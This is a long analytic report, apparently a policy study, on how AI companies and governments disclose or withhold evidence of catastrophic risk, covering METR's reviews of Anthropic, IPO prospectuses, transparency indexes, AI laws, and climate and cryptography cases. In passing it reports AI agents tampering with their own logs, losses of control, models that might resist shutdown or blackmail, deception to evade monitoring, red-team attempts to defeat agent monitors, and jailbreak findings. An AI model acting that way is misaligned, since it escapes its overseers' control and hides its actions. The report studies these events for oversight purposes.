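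Outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic redacted evidence to protect the public or to protect its lead over rivals, because the same deletion does both. METR could tell, and in 2025 it judged Anthropic's much smaller redactions justified. In November 2026 it warned readers that they would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal. It also said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Cotra (2026) had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

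### Concealment, lag or judgement

The November redactions withheld information openly. METR announced them and described their effect, and Anthropic defended them in public. Judging the August understatement requires the three-part test of what Anthropic knew, what it said and whether the difference misled people.

If METR is right, the public account was milder than the evidence inside the company. It is much less clear that the people who approved the account believed in the faster pace. Analysts can disagree about the same data, as METR's own team did, and METR called it only plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. McCandlish said in November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he did not say when he had reached them.

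Timing explains some of the gap between August and November. The August report covered February to July. Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July and two more between August and October, and adding the newest models raised the estimate. Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its September system card for Opus 5.5 and at about 1.7 in its card for Haiku 5.5, before METR's figure of 1.9. The company appears to have been updating its estimate in public. But METR's complaint was about the pace at the time of the August report, so later models cannot explain all of the gap.

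A difference in definitions may explain more. Anthropic's August statement compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared it with past speed. METR estimated in October that progress was running at 2 times the old rate and that AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase. If those estimates are right, progress without AI would run at about 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes research about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2). Anthropic could therefore truthfully have said, even in October, that AI had not doubled its speed. The 1.7 figure is rough, and it would be higher if it accounted for the small amount of help AI was already giving in the earlier period. The calculation also does not settle whether Anthropic had reached its threshold, which compares the present with the past.

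It is also uncertain whether the August report misled anyone. Readers learned that AI was speeding up research and that Anthropic was less sure of its rating than before, but they underestimated the speed-up. The November figures surprised some well-informed people. Zvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration and that one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But they had general reasons to doubt a large speed-up, such as diminishing returns to research, and may not have been relying on Anthropic's report.

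Anthropic had motives both to publicize fast progress and to hide it. Fast progress attracts investors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. But admitting that it had reached the threshold would have brought its own safety commitments into force. Anthropic first wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, then revised this within days to say that it had. Giving METR both versions of the report would also have been unwise for a company trying to hide the pace.

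If METR read the evidence correctly, the August report was therefore an understatement, but nobody has shown that it was concealment. Internal estimates dated July and August would show what the people who approved the report believed. Zvi endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

### Companies that nobody has reviewed

All of this evidence comes from companies that agreed to be reviewed and decided what METR could look at. In the four-company exercise, any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out, so a fifth could have joined, disliked METR's questions and left. Outsiders cannot tell a company that left from one that never took part, and in Dye's model companies can benefit from hiding information under this kind of uncertainty.

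Anthropic has volunteered the most for outside review. METR's list of publications, *Updates*, includes five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports from October 2025 to November 2026 and none of another company's. METR has mostly done other kinds of work with OpenAI, such as testing new models before release and spending three weeks with Redwood Research trying to defeat OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. That attempt exposed several new weaknesses, as a similar one at Anthropic had in March, so companies may fail to report a weakness because they have not found it.

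The public knows that Anthropic understated its acceleration only because Anthropic invited METR to review its evidence. A company with worse to hide would have more reason to refuse a review, so the unreviewed companies may well be less candid, although some may just be smaller or less organised. Zvi points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that even Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

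METR also depends on the companies. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it makes heavy use of free access to their models. It also needs the companies' consent to do these reviews, whereas a bank cannot refuse inspection. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have signed a White House agreement on independent evaluation, according to UA.News. How much the agreement adds will depend on whether a company can still choose its reviewer, limit the questions or withdraw without telling the public.

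## What companies disclose to investors, regulators and the public

Anthropic chose to let METR read its files, but a company that wants to sell shares to the American public must describe its risks in a prospectus, a document for investors filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 93 of the 335 pages deal with risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". SpaceX, the rocket company that bought Elon Musk's AI firm xAI in February, filed its own prospectus earlier in the year. Its risk section takes up 38 of more than 250 pages, according to an Associated Press story in Mint.

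Anthropic gave about 28 per cent of its prospectus to risks and SpaceX at most 15 per cent. These shares are a poor measure of candour because of the way companies write risk sections.

### Why a prospectus lists so many dangers

Lawyers put nearly every risk in a prospectus because investors who lose money can sue the company for leaving out an important one, while an unnecessary warning does it almost no harm. Wang (2026), reporting for Reuters on an early version of SpaceX's filing, notes that risk factors are meant to inform investors and also shield companies from later liability. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

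Anthropic's list of risks runs from threats to humanity to the loss of key staff and local opposition to data centres. A long list can hide a serious risk from a hurried reader almost as well as leaving it out would. Wording also spreads from one company to another. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) covers more than 30,000 annual reports to the SEC and finds that the share of companies mentioning AI risks rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to 43 per cent in 2024. Many of the statements were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risk.

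A specific statement is better evidence than a long section because it could turn out to be wrong. Anthropic made some specific statements in its prospectus, including a warning that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The prospectus also contains the statement about Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research that the company corrected within days. Fear of lawsuits may have prompted the correction, though Anthropic could also have concluded only that week that it had met the threshold.

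Securities law requires companies to disclose what matters to people buying shares. The prospectus therefore presents a catastrophe as a source of lawsuits, regulation and lost reputation, and Mint quotes several passages that end with harm to "our business". A company has much less reason to disclose a danger that would harm people other than its investors and that nobody would trace back to it.

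Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The sentence that names this risk does use the passive voice, saying that AI systems would be dangerous if they "were misused, replicated, weaponized". It does not say who would do these things, and it gives no date or probability. Zvi expects AI to be very dangerous, so he would probably find any prospectus too mild. Elsewhere the filing is blunter, warning that models could "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail to avoid being switched off, and that new models could arrive too fast for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them.

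### What the same companies tell everyone else

Exxon and Mobil were more candid in private than in their newspaper advertisements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has been more alarming in public than the company's lawyers were in its prospectus. According to Mint, he warned in September that AI might, within a year and perhaps within six months, be able to direct large numbers of agents to seize control of the whole internet. People can check that forecast because it has a timeframe, whereas the corresponding passages in the prospectus give no dates for the events they describe.

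Anthropic also uses its concern about risk as a selling point. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei had centred the company's brand on safety and transparency by November 2025, and some people in Silicon Valley accused him of exaggerating the danger to help the business. He said his concerns were genuine. The argument can't be settled from the prospectus, because even a company that privately doubted its chief executive's warnings would have to include them. Investors would have a strong case if it left out a danger that he had described on television.

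Wang found that SpaceX's filing, by contrast, was far more cautious than Musk's recent public statements about building AI data centres in space and settling Mars. The filing is also more cautious than Musk about Grok, xAI's chatbot. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's spicy mode as a risk* quotes Musk's rule for Grok's image generator, "if it's allowed in an R-rated movie, it's allowed in Grok Imagine". SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carry heightened risks, including sexual images of people who did not consent. It also discloses investigations into whether people used the company's AI to create sexualised images of children.

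In its passages on Grok and on AI regulation, SpaceX lists deepfakes, bias, defamation and privacy, which are serious harms but not catastrophic risks. It mentions California's SB 53 and a similar New York law mainly as burdens that could raise its costs or force it to remove features. It describes catastrophe in orbit more vividly, saying that a cyberattack on its satellites could set off a chain of collisions and make whole orbits unusable. Its lawyers could presumably have imagined a chain of events leading to an AI catastrophe as well.

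Outsiders tried to fill some of the gaps before SpaceX sold its shares. Several AI safety groups signed a letter arguing that xAI's poor safety record could complicate how investors saw the combined company, according to WIRED. They included Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit co-founded by two former OpenAI employees. The SOC Investment Group also wrote a letter, complaining that the filing left out a post in which Musk said xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up" after staff departures, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*. Musk's post was already public, so the omission could mislead only investors who relied on the prospectus.

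CII (2026), an association of institutional investors, objected to the way SpaceX combined its governance rules with provisions on shareholder litigation. If such provisions make it harder for shareholders to sue, they also weaken a company's incentive to be candid in its prospectus.

Better evidence about Anthropic's filing may already exist in its earlier drafts and its correspondence with the SEC. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft. Companies that file confidentially must publish their earlier drafts before they start marketing the shares, and the SEC normally releases its correspondence with a company after its review. Researchers can then see whether Anthropic's lawyers wrote the warnings about humanity in the first draft, added them after events such as the Hugging Face breach, or added them because the SEC asked.

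### Two scorecards

Few people read prospectuses or system cards, so researchers have tried to condense what companies publish into scores. The most detailed attempt is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which checked 13 companies against 100 questions about what they disclose, with 34 on the resources that go into a model, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its use after release. A company earns a point for each adequate disclosure and can contest the scoring. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) still treated this third edition of the index as the latest in October 2026.

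The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. In 2025, IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5, Google's by 6, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37.

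The fall is partly a result of how the researchers ran the index:

- They rewrote the questions in 2025 for the first time, a change that Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out when it reports the drop.
- They added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which averaged about 24 between them and pulled the overall figure down.
- In 2024 companies had to submit reports on themselves, and the companies published new information on an average of 16.6 questions in the process. In 2025 six companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not, so the researchers looked for the information themselves.

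Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 even though it submitted a report in 2025, so a missing report cannot explain the drop. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had disclosed before. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the higher scorers, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for its model, but it withheld both figures a year later.

Little of the index concerns catastrophic risk. Its sections on risks and safeguards have only five questions each out of 100, while other questions cover water use, office structure and what the company pays the people who label its data. IBM's score of 95 therefore does not show that it is the most candid company about catastrophic risk. Wan and colleagues also note that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all ranked in the middle. They suggest that the big companies want to avoid a low rank but gain little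 from a high one. Under the unravelling argument, by contrast, a company should keep disclosing for as long as it can distinguish itself from a worse rival.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, publishes the other scorecard, the AI Safety Index. Its panel of experts grades companies on their conduct as well as their disclosures. Davies' *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* (2025) reports that the winter 2025 edition covered eight companies and concluded that none had a credible plan to prevent catastrophic risks. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+. Google DeepMind received a C, as did OpenAI, which had received a C+ in the winter. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that Meta rose from sixth to fourth, xAI fell from fourth to seventh, and xAI, DeepSeek and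 Mistral received failing grades. The institute's main finding was that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments as their models grew more powerful.

Letter grades depend on the graders' judgement, and the Future of Life Institute has a side in the debate, having called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful models. Its categories can also be loose. Its 2025 evidence sheet on whether company leaders talk openly about extreme risks, *Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement*, credits Amodei with warning that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. Job losses on that scale would mean a terrible recession, but not a catastrophe comparable to mass death.

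Both scorecards mostly reward publication, and neither shows whether what a company publishes is true. A month after Anthropic topped the safety index, it published the August risk report that METR later said understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. A scorer would still have given Anthropic credit for publishing the report, which is reasonable because publication allowed METR to criticise it.

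### Late and missing system cards

A system card is most useful on the day a company releases a model, when customers are deciding whether to use it and outside researchers can start checking the company's tests. In July 2023 leading AI companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on all their significant new models. Since 2025 several models have come out without one:

- Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first, short card about three weeks later. Google considered the March version experimental.
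- OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
- xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August.

None of these delays shows that the company had found something alarming. But each company decided for itself what counted as a release or a frontier model, and so whether its promise applied. Google's reason is hard to accept because the public could already use the model, and an experimental model can cause the same harm as a finished one. OpenAI's reason is better if GPT-4.1 was no more dangerous than models it had already documented, but readers had to trust the company on that.

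The companies may have published late because their staff were in a hurry. If so, the delays would not depend on the results, whereas a company hiding bad results would publish late when the results were bad. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would need to compare how long each model's card took with how worrying its contents were, across dozens of models.

### What the new laws require

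California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, so companies can't decide for themselves which models qualify. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must report on each new model at release. They must also publish and follow a safety framework, a document explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law allows them to weaken their commitments, but they must publish any important change to the framework, with their reasons, within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. The European Union's AI Act is broader, and most large developers have agreed to comply with it by following a voluntary code of practice, though Meta refused to sign.

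| Law | What the public gets | What officials get | Time allowed for reporting incidents | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety framework | Incident reports | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
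| EU AI Act and code of practice | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where these help to assess or reduce risks | Full frameworks and model reports; incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Under the European approach, officials receive a fuller document than the public does, so staff at the EU's AI Office can compare a company's confidential account with its public one. METR can make this comparison only when a company invites it to. California's government receives little information about a new model beyond what the public gets, except about incidents and internal use.

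SB 53 requires companies to report only a narrow set of incidents. Loss of control or theft of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring is reportable only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents' tampering with their own logs fell under the deception rule. Many of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI later counted may not have been reportable under any rule.

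The public will learn little even about the incidents that companies report. California's public-records law exempts the reports, and from January 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names. The case for secrecy is that detailed reports could help attackers, and that companies might report more freely if rivals and journalists cannot read them. But without names, customers cannot tell careful companies from reckless ones, and careful companies share the blame for the reckless ones' incidents.

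Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, which also protects employees who report dangers. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that OpenAI rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without some of the safeguards that the group believed OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods, that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had complied with the law. The dispute shows that a company is harder to prosecute when its promises are vague.

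The $1 million penalty is also small. Zvi puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, so the fine equals about eight minutes of revenue. A developer that would lose a large contract by admitting a failure might sensibly prefer to pay it. The European maximum of 3 per cent of turnover would be large enough to change that decision, but the European Commission has been able to impose it on developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026.

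### What mandatory reporting did to factory pollution

AI disclosure laws are too new for anyone to measure their effects, but an American law on toxic chemicals has a record of several decades. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded two years later with a law requiring factories to report their annual releases of each listed chemical. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes each factory's figures in the Toxics Release Inventory.

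Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999, although the reporting rule did not require companies to pollute less. The economist James Hamilton found that listed companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out in 1989. Journalists were also more likely to write about the companies with the largest releases. Publishing the figures therefore gave managers a new reason to cut emissions. Some of the fall in releases must have had other causes, since Congress tightened the rules on air pollution in 1990.

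Factories report their own figures, and the law lets them estimate releases without installing new monitors, so a manager who prefers not to know can avoid measuring. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always match a similar fall in pollution in the air. For lead and nitric acid, the digits in the companies' figures also did not follow the pattern that genuine measurements usually produce, which suggests that some plants were not reporting accurately. Disclosure probably did reduce pollution, but by less than the companies reported.

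AI incidents are harder to count than the pounds of lead reported in the US Toxics Release Inventory. Reducing them may also require changing the product, whereas a company can release less lead without changing what it sells. California's version for AI also leaves out company names, which seem to have mattered most in 1989 because they let investors sell shares in the worst polluters.

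## Government reports on climate and AI that were withheld, edited or delayed

Few laws specify what governments must publish about the catastrophic risks they study, although California and the European Union now have such rules for AI companies. Ministers can usually decide whether, when and in what form to publish an unwelcome assessment. Freedom-of-information laws limit that power, but mainly for documents that outsiders already know to request.

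### Britain's assessment of ecosystem collapse

British officials have assessed how the collapse of ecosystems such as the Amazon rainforest would affect national security. The causes of collapse they considered include climate change, land clearance and pollution. According to The Ecologist's *Biodiversity loss 'threat to security'*, the environment department led the work and consulted the Ministry of Defence and the Joint Intelligence Committee, the senior officials who endorse intelligence assessments before ministers see them.

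The government planned to publish the assessment in autumn 2025, before the UN climate conference in Brazil, but cancelled the launch. Newspapers reported that Downing Street, the prime minister's office, had blocked it as too negative. Murray reports in *Government accused of 'suppressing' report warning of catastrophic climate risks* that insiders disliked its warnings that tropical deforestation could raise British food prices. The environmental columnist George Monbiot gives a second reported motive, that the assessment would draw attention to the government's failure to act (Monbiot (2026), in *30 x Never*). All these accounts of the motive rest on anonymous sources.

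Green Alliance, an environmental think tank, then made a freedom-of-information request, and on 20 January 2026 the government published a 14-page text. Later that week The Times reported that it had seen a longer version with more serious warnings.

Even the published version of the UK government's *Global biodiversity loss, ecosystem collapse and national security* (2026) rates it a "realistic possibility" that some ecosystems will start to collapse from 2030. British analysts define that term as a chance of about 40 to just under 50 per cent. The report's analysts had low confidence in the 2030 date. They also judged that Britain would be unlikely to maintain its food security if ecosystem collapse led countries to compete for food. The table compares the published text with what Murray and Monbiot relay from The Times.

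| Subject | Published version | Longer version, as The Times reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Himalayan water | The Himalayas are one of six critical regions; conflict over water will become more likely | Falling rivers would "almost certainly escalate tensions" between China, India and Pakistan, with nuclear war a possibility |
| Migration and politics | Millions displaced; polarisation grows in places short of food and water | More migration to Europe and "more polarised and populist politics in the UK" |
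| Competition for food | A danger to Britain, with no date | A realistic possibility by the 2030s |
| NATO | No mention | Drawn into conflicts over land that can still produce food reliably |
| Further warming | Collapse could accelerate climate change | Tipping points could set off runaway warming |

The published version keeps the general danger but omits several of its most specific consequences. The most serious omission is the passage on nuclear war, the outcome most likely to cause mass death. According to the Labour MP Toby Perkins, ITV News also described that passage (Perkins (2026), in *Averting the path to disaster*). This makes it less likely that The Times misread the document, although both outlets may have had the same source. Murray lists Britain's dependence on imports for 40 per cent of its food among the longer version's points, but the published version includes it too.

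Nothing in the published text indicates that it was shortened or shows where passages are missing. The missing passages were therefore a deep secret in Pozen's sense for a few days, until The Times's story made them a shallow secret.

### The government's reasons

MPs have asked for the full text several times. In March the environment minister Mary Creagh replied that the assessment was already on the government's website, and described it as a way to plan for shocks "credible enough to warrant preparation" (Parallel Parliament, *Environment Protection*, 2026). In June she told the Commons that it "does not make predictions or set policy" (Westminster Brief, *Global Biodiversity Loss and Ecosystem Collapse*). In July she told a committee that the redacted version should provide enough information (Carroll, *Ecosystem Collapse Threatens UK National Security, Spy Chiefs Warn*, 2026).

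Her point about predictions has some force. The analysts were describing a reasonable worst case, the most severe outcome that planners still treat as plausible, and journalists often blur the difference between that and a prediction. Novara Media's *Zack Polanski Demands Full Release of Report Warning of Ecosystem Collapse* (2026), for example, says the report "predicts" a security crisis. The published text also overstates the confidence level of one judgement, which an editor trying to correct exaggeration could have fixed. It gives "high confidence" to the judgement that every critical ecosystem is on a pathway to collapse, but its note on confidence gives that level only to the finding that the ecosystems are degrading. The note gives low confidence to the exact timing and pathways of collapse.

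But a worst case needs a clear label, which the published version has, and the government publishes other worst cases without difficulty. Its 2023 National Risk Register described a pandemic that could kill 840,000 people in Britain.

Diplomacy would be a better reason for some of the cuts. Officials might not want to tell three nuclear powers that Britain thinks they could fight over water, and British information law lets them withhold material that would harm international relations if the public interest favours doing so. But diplomacy would not explain cutting the passage on populism in Britain. It also looks like a weaker reason because American intelligence agencies publicly named India and Pakistan in a 2021 estimate as two of 11 countries of particular concern over climate change.

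It is unclear whether Downing Street blocked the long version or the short one. At a hearing of the Environmental Audit Committee (2026), the chair described the assessment as an internal document never intended for publication, and the published text as "effectively the highlights". Press reports of a cancelled launch seem to contradict this, but both could be right if officials had prepared a public summary of a secret assessment. The published text gives some support for this explanation. It cites a 2023 study of nine environmental limits, with a note that a new version came out after drafting. The latest update appeared in September 2025, so most of the public text may have existed before the planned launch. If so, Downing Street found even the milder public summary too negative.

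In the week of publication, a government spokesperson told reporters that Britain was "one of the most food-secure nations in the world" and that, because of international trade, disruption from bad weather or disease did not affect the overall security of supply. This doesn't strictly contradict the assessment, which is about future losses of whole food-growing regions. But someone who heard only the spokesperson would have thought the risk much milder than the government's analysts did.

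On the evidence so far, the public account understated the risks, and this would be concealment if Downing Street acted for the reasons the anonymous sources gave. The longer text would show how much milder the public account was. Green Alliance asked for the full assessment and its evidence in its *Briefing for biodiversity loss ecosystem collapse and UK national security debate* (2026), written for a parliamentary debate on 3 September 2026. Zack Polanski, the Green Party's leader, repeated the demand that month.

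Caroline Lucas, a former Green leader, argues in The Nerve that a second report makes this a pattern. Civil servants in the environment department's "futures team" wrote it to brief whichever government won the 2024 election. They warned that Britain's food security was "at risk of catastrophic failure", possibly by the end of the decade. The report did not reach the official handover documents, and Ben Cooke, a journalist at The Times, made it public. If Lucas is right about the handover, incoming ministers may never have read the report. In that case they were not hiding it, and the failure lies with the officials who chose what ministers saw. Those officials may have thought the warning inconvenient, or thought that a small team, since disbanded, had overstated its case.

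### Australia's unpublished intelligence assessment

Australia's government has withheld an entire climate assessment, though it acknowledges that the assessment exists. After the May 2022 election, the new Labor government asked the Office of National Intelligence, which coordinates the country's spy agencies, to examine the security risks of climate change. The office reported by the end of that year. Ministers have refused to release even a declassified version, citing national security, despite appeals from other politicians and from retired commanders such as Admiral Chris Barrie, a former head of the armed forces.

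In September 2025 the same government published a National Climate Risk Assessment. It estimated that 1.5 million people in coastal communities would face risks from rising seas by 2050, and that heat deaths in Sydney would rise by 444 per cent if the world warmed by 3°C. The assessment concentrates on harm inside Australia, so it cannot replace an analysis of conflict or state collapse in Asia.

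The government released the public report three days before announcing a new target for cutting emissions. The report helped to justify that target, whereas a warning about regional wars would mostly have raised questions about defence and diplomacy. The timing is consistent with a government publishing alarming findings when they support its policies, but one pair of reports is not enough to show a pattern. Outsiders also cannot compare the two reports, because nobody has leaked the secret one.

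### White House control over American climate science

The evidence for the American cases from the 2000s is stronger because official investigators obtained the drafts. In June 2005 the New York Times published leaked pages of federal climate reports with handwritten changes by Philip Cooney, chief of staff at the White House Council on Environmental Quality and a former lobbyist for the American Petroleum Institute. In one place he inserted "significant and fundamental" before "uncertainties". He resigned within days and went to work for ExxonMobil.

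After Democrats won control of Congress in 2006, the House oversight committee obtained more than 27,000 pages of documents. Its report, *Political Interference with Climate Change Science Under the Bush Administration* (2007), counts at least 294 edits by Cooney and his colleagues to a single document, the government's strategic plan for climate research. Of these, 181 emphasised uncertainty and 113 played down the human role in global warming. The White House also rewrote the climate section of a 2003 report by the Environmental Protection Agency so heavily that the agency dropped the section rather than publish something its staff thought inaccurate.

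Cooney testified that he had relied on a 2001 National Academy of Sciences report, which did contain caveats. That could explain a few of the changes, but it is a poor explanation for hundreds of them, nearly all in the same direction.

In late 2005, NASA press officers restricted climate scientist James Hansen's contact with journalists after he called for prompt cuts in emissions. NASA's inspector general investigated and concluded in 2008 that from autumn 2004 to early 2006 the press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" climate science for the general public. Investigators found no sign that NASA had blocked the research itself, and its scientists continued to publish in journals. Exxon likewise published candid papers for specialists but gave the public a more doubtful account.

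The case closest to suppressing a warning about catastrophe dates from 2019. Rod Schoonover, an analyst in the State Department's intelligence bureau, called climate change "possibly catastrophic" in written testimony prepared for a House committee. White House officials objected. Schoonover spoke at the hearing, but the committee did not receive his written statement for its record. The New York Times later published a draft with an official's comments, one of which dismissed "tipping points" as a slogan for the scientifically illiterate. Schoonover resigned and two years later led a study on ecological security, which the British assessment cites.

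Since 2025 the Trump administration has mostly removed information or stopped collecting it. Besides dismissing the people writing the next National Climate Assessment, it took down the website that carried the earlier editions. The site went offline in mid-2025, though copies survive in a federal archive and elsewhere. The intelligence agencies' public Annual Threat Assessment left out climate change that year, after more than a decade of including it. When Senator Angus King asked why, Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, said she had focused on the most extreme and direct threats. In May 2025 the weather agency NOAA stopped updating its list of disasters that had cost at least a billion dollars.

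These actions conceal little, because thousands of people already have copies of the documents. Ending the data collection may matter more, since nobody can leak an assessment that officials never commissioned. Whether ending it counts as strategic ignorance depends on the motive. An administration would also cut the research if it thought the risk was exaggerated, and this one has openly said that it does think so.

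### Government tests of AI models

The clearest reported case of a government shelving AI safety work involves the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In October 2024, NIST helped run an exercise at a security conference in Virginia in which teams attacked several AI systems, including one of Meta's Llama models. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the teams had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, and that NIST had never published the results. People involved told the magazine that NIST had held back several AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration.

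Few of the study's findings amounted to a catastrophic risk. Models gave false information, leaked personal data and helped with cyberattacks, though one team, writing in languages such as Gujarati, got a model to explain how to join terrorist groups. The case is better evidence of political caution than of a hidden catastrophe. The study was ready near the end of the Biden administration, so staff may have acted on what they expected the new officials to want, without being ordered to.

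Governments also deliberately keep other test results private. Britain's AI Security Institute examines models before and after release, and in May 2024 it published results for five large models identified only by colours. Its American counterpart, within NIST, has agreements with companies to test their models and tell them what it finds. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it named. The testers didn't need DeepSeek's permission because the company had released the models' weights publicly. American companies could refuse access if they disliked the publicity.

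Keeping individual test results secret can be reasonable, because a published list of prompts that extract advice on pathogens would help people who want to cause harm. The name of a model that failed a test is less sensitive and is useful to customers. The risk of revealing dangerous details therefore doesn't justify leaving out the models' names, even if testers can't get access otherwise.

### The December 2026 cryptography findings

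In late 2026 two AI companies and several governments had to decide what to publish about threats to cryptography, the mathematics of secure messages, when the details could help attackers. Cryptography protects banking, medical records and military communications. On 30 November Anthropic published a theoretical attack on some of the newer "post-quantum" methods, which cryptographers designed to resist quantum computers. Two days later the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned, without saying what the problems were, that AI companies had found problems affecting systems in current use. It urged the operators of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer methods.

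On Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Monday's. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

Anthropic and OpenAI said on Saturday that they had discovered the weaknesses, in a joint statement on Anthropic's website (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They wrote that the weaknesses did not affect the government's post-quantum standards or pose an immediate threat to the public. They also said they would not publish their methods or the exact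 dates of discovery.

The withholding was declared, and the public learned that a danger existed, who had found it and what to do about it. Anthropic's earlier conduct supports the security explanation, since the security argument recommends withholding details only when they could do harm. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described two other attacks in detail, neither of which affected any system in use.

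The statement omits the discovery dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the companies and the government spent three weeks or six months deciding what to reveal. Publishing the dates might help adversaries judge how hard the attack is to find, but it would also show any unreasonable delay.

Outsiders also cannot confirm that the threat is not immediate. Whitehouse agreed that it is not, but the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner, and he referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA. The companies' plans point to some urgency, since they have brought forward the migration of their systems from several years away to the first half of 2027. Britain has kept its target of moving the highest-priority systems by about the end of 2030. That difference might reflect what the companies know, or only that two technology firms can replace their software faster than a country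 can. Delay also puts long-lived secrets at risk, because adversaries can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it later, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains.

Partial disclosure also confused people. The NSA called the findings a "significant threat", while a joint statement from the NSA and two other agencies on the same day said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The two statements are compatible, but *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even security experts struggled to judge the danger. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and an American official said that people "don't need to hoard food". People who know that somebody is withholding a fact may imagine something worse than the truth, and this sceptical response is rational in Milgrom's model.

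The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies do not mention such a request in their joint statement, though they argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things. If the New York Times is right, the companies publicly argued their side of a dispute without disclosing that it existed.

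### Grave warnings that governments published

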